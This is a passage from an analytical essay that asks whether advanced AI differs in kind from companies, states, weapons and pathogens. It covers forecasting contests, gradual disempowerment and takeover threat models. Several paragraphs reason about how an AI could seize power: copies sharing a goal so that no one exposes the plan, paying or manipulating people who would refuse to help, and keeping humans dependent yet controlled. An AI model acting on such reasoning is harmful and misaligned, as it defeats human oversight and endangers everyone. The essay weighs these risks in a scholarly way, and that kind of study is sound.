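| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The AI team consisted of the ten best systems, and a team of all 274 did much worse, scoring −12.1.

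AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines. They finished first, second and fifth on September 5, 2026, the first time an AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reached a similar conclusion using a different set of questions. A forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company warns in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that tournament results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head comparisons.

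The prediction has held so far, because AI has matched teams of trained people without clearly beating them. This evidence is indirect, since the contests cover many subjects besides geopolitics. The prediction also looks much less secure than it did a year earlier, when the professionals were 20 points ahead. If people are close to the limit set by chance, AI scores should now level off near the professionals' scores. A wide AI lead in the next few seasons would mean that the limit applied only to people. The change between spring and summer was too small to distinguish these possibilities.

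AI may also be weaker at the questions that matter most for planning. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still think AI trails the best human forecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. An AI choosing between plans has to answer many such questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can use AI too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this makes the claim true by construction, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people with AI. It gives the example of chess. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything.

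Comparing people who use AI with the same AI working alone can fix the prediction. If the people make better forecasts, they are adding something to the AI's work. If they would do better by accepting every answer the AI gives, their supervision no longer improves the forecasts, though it might still prevent misuse.

Skill at forecasting is an incomplete guide to power. Grace observes that some tasks have little room for improvement beyond human level. For example, AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can. In a contest, however, a player only needs to be better than the opponent. An AI that broke into computers slightly faster than people could repair them might gain a lot of power without being much better than people at predicting elections.

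### What other dangers lack

The table gives rough judgements comparing advanced AI with five more familiar things. Advanced AI here means systems that can carry out long plans and are somewhat more capable than those of 2026.

| | Goals of its own | Copying | Speed | Opacity of goals | Acts without human cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Probably, learned in training | Fast and exact, if hardware is available | Far above human speed on many tasks | High, though developers can inspect its workings | Partly: people still supply chips and electricity |
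| Company | Yes, through its owners and staff | Slow and inexact | Human | Moderate: staff and records reveal much | No |
| State | Yes, through its rulers and officials | Very rare | Human, often slow | Moderate: rulers can hide their aims | No |
| Nuclear weapon | No | Needs rare materials and factories | Destroys a city in seconds | No goals to hide | No |
| Pathogen | No | Copies itself inside its hosts | Spreads over days or weeks | No goals to hide | Yes, once it is spreading |
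| Ordinary software | No, only its programmers' | Fast and exact | Very fast | Low: programmers can read the code | Sometimes, as with a computer worm |

Instrumental convergence applies only to things with goals, which excludes bombs, pathogens and ordinary software. A pathogen can evolve resistance to a drug, but it can't plan a way to stop the drug from being made. Companies and states also have goals, however, and money and influence are as useful to them as they would be to an AI.

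The ability to act without human cooperation makes the biggest difference, because it raises the chance of success in Carlsmith's takeover formula. A company has almost no chance of disempowering everyone because it would need people's help, so an attempt is hardly ever worthwhile even though the incentive exists. An AI that could do the same work without people would have the same incentive and far fewer obstacles.

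AI doesn't yet have this independence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses the suggestion by Blake Richards and others that a superintelligence would preserve humanity because it would need people to provide energy, chips and data centres. On their view, it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and people would have many chances to intervene before then. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could earn money in financial markets, persuade people to help it and manipulate those who refused.

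The reply shows that people can cooperate without knowing what they are helping to do. A technician who replaces a broken server doesn't usually know what the server is for. An AI that depends on people therefore has a good reason not to kill them, at least for a while, but a weaker reason to leave them in charge, since it could depend on them and still control them, as farmers do with cattle.

Copying an AI can change how likely a takeover attempt is to succeed, as well as its scale. The company's plan was likely to fail because any one of 500 people could expose it. If 500 copies of an AI have the same goal and would all make the same decision, there is only one decision that could expose the plan. If each separate decision has a 1% chance of being a refusal, the plan stays secret 99% of the time with the AI copies, compared with 0.7% with the employees.

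A commenter on Carlsmith's essay disputes the assumption that copies of an AI would work together. Intelligent people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but they don't see themselves as a group and want different things. An AI that proposed a takeover to other AIs would risk exposure each time, and one trained to catch deception might report it.

Whether copies of a model would cooperate depends on what they want. Copies that all want the world to contain more paperclips have a reason to help each other, but copies that each want a high score on their own task may be rivals, even though their motives are identical. Højmark and colleagues didn't establish whether a reward-seeking model would care about its copies' rewards. Experiments could test this by giving one copy a chance to expose another's cheating.

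Speed mainly increases the scale of the danger. The forecaster in *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, which is 80 times faster if his week has 40 hours. A fast system is more likely to succeed because it gets more done and leaves people less time to react, but speed gives it no new reason to seek power. People already deal with fast machines by adding automatic limits. For example, regulators introduced new circuit breakers for financial markets after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part.

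The opacity of an AI's goals makes it harder for people to tell which systems would act on the incentive and to stop them in time, but it doesn't strengthen the incentive either. Human motives are opaque as well, but people have long experience of one another, and a company's employees can report what its managers are planning. On the other hand, developers can examine a model's internal workings in a way that no investigator can examine a chief executive's brain. If research on those workings goes well, AI goals could eventually become easier to check than human ones.

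### Losing control without a takeover

People could be disempowered without any AI seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, these institutions have less reason to look after people, and voting and consumer choice may have much less influence. These losses can also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence politics, and governments that no longer depend on workers' taxes would have less reason to resist.

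Hanson makes a similar forecast in his Quillette essay. He divides the world into AI systems, people who own AI or the things it needs, and everyone else. As AI becomes more valuable, the first two groups should grow richer relative to the third, which includes almost everyone alive today.

Suppose the third group starts with 60% of all wealth, and its wealth grows by 2% a year while everyone else's grows by 10%. After 30 years its members are about 80% richer than they were, but they own only 13% of the total. Nobody has stolen anything, and most of them might be pleased with their standard of living, but they would have much less influence over how society works.

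Hanson proposes that people buy insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if AI suddenly takes most jobs. This could keep people from starving, but only while somebody enforces the contracts. Hanson accepts that people might no longer be at the centre of civilisation, and notes that many critics would find this unacceptable even if AI systems had earned their position fairly.

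Early steps in this direction can look harmless. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the AI forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, and some of its customers use its forecasts when they trade. If such forecasts become better than an official's judgement, the official will find it hard to justify ignoring them, and could make fewer and fewer of the decisions while keeping the authority to make them.

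The mechanism behind gradual disempowerment isn't new. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its citizens more easily than one that lives on their taxes, but it still needs people to serve as soldiers. AI might replace many more kinds of human contribution at once. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to operate the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen again, with a growing share of jobs consisting of controlling AI. Their forecast depends on people remaining useful as supervisors. If people stop adding anything to supervision, as happened in chess, AI will replace them in that work too, and gradual disempowerment will be much more specific to AI than the oil comparison suggests.

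The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI weaken political and economic institutions until society can no longer recover from a shock. For instance, cyberattacks might damage essential services after false information has destroyed public trust in the people trying to restore them.

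This is less specific to AI than gradual disempowerment. People commit fraud, spread propaganda and attack computers without AI, and AI mostly makes these things easier and more common. Narayanan and Kapoor have related worries about inequality, surveillance and the decline of democracy, though they think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. A society that was already good at dealing with these problems before AI would be better able to deal with them afterwards.

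People build AI systems, so one could say that human failings lie behind every AI risk, including a takeover. Swoboda and colleagues answer that the claim is then trivial, since one could trace any harm from technology back to somebody's mistake. A takeover still differs from many accumulative harms. Those harms would shrink if people stopped making new mistakes, because people have to keep causing them, whereas a capable AI already acting on a bad goal would carry on.

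### Where the difference is one of kind

The claim that power is useful does not, on its own, identify a danger particular to advanced AI, as Grace's rewritten argument shows. Neither does Hanson's worry about descendants with strange values. Accumulative risk is not particular to AI either, although AI can make the individual harms larger. Advanced AI changes the risk of gradual disempowerment only in degree as long as institutions still need large numbers of people.

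Power-seeking passes the test when a system has its own goals, can make copies that share them, and no longer needs people to carry out its plans. Nothing else in the table has all three properties. A company has goals but needs people to carry out its plans, while a pathogen can spread without human help but has no goals. Only a system with all three properties could have a realistic chance of gaining the near-absolute power that Tarsney's strongest result concerns.

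No existing AI system can do without human help, and whether one ever will depends partly on whether machines can take over physical work. Benchmark scores could keep rising for years while people still made the chips, repaired the power lines and guarded the data centres. During that time, the ordinary controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have many ways to take effect. They say their essay doesn't cover what comes after the world of advanced AI it describes. If machines took over most of that work, a comparison with companies would no longer be very reassuring, because a company has never been able to replace everyone who might refuse to help it.
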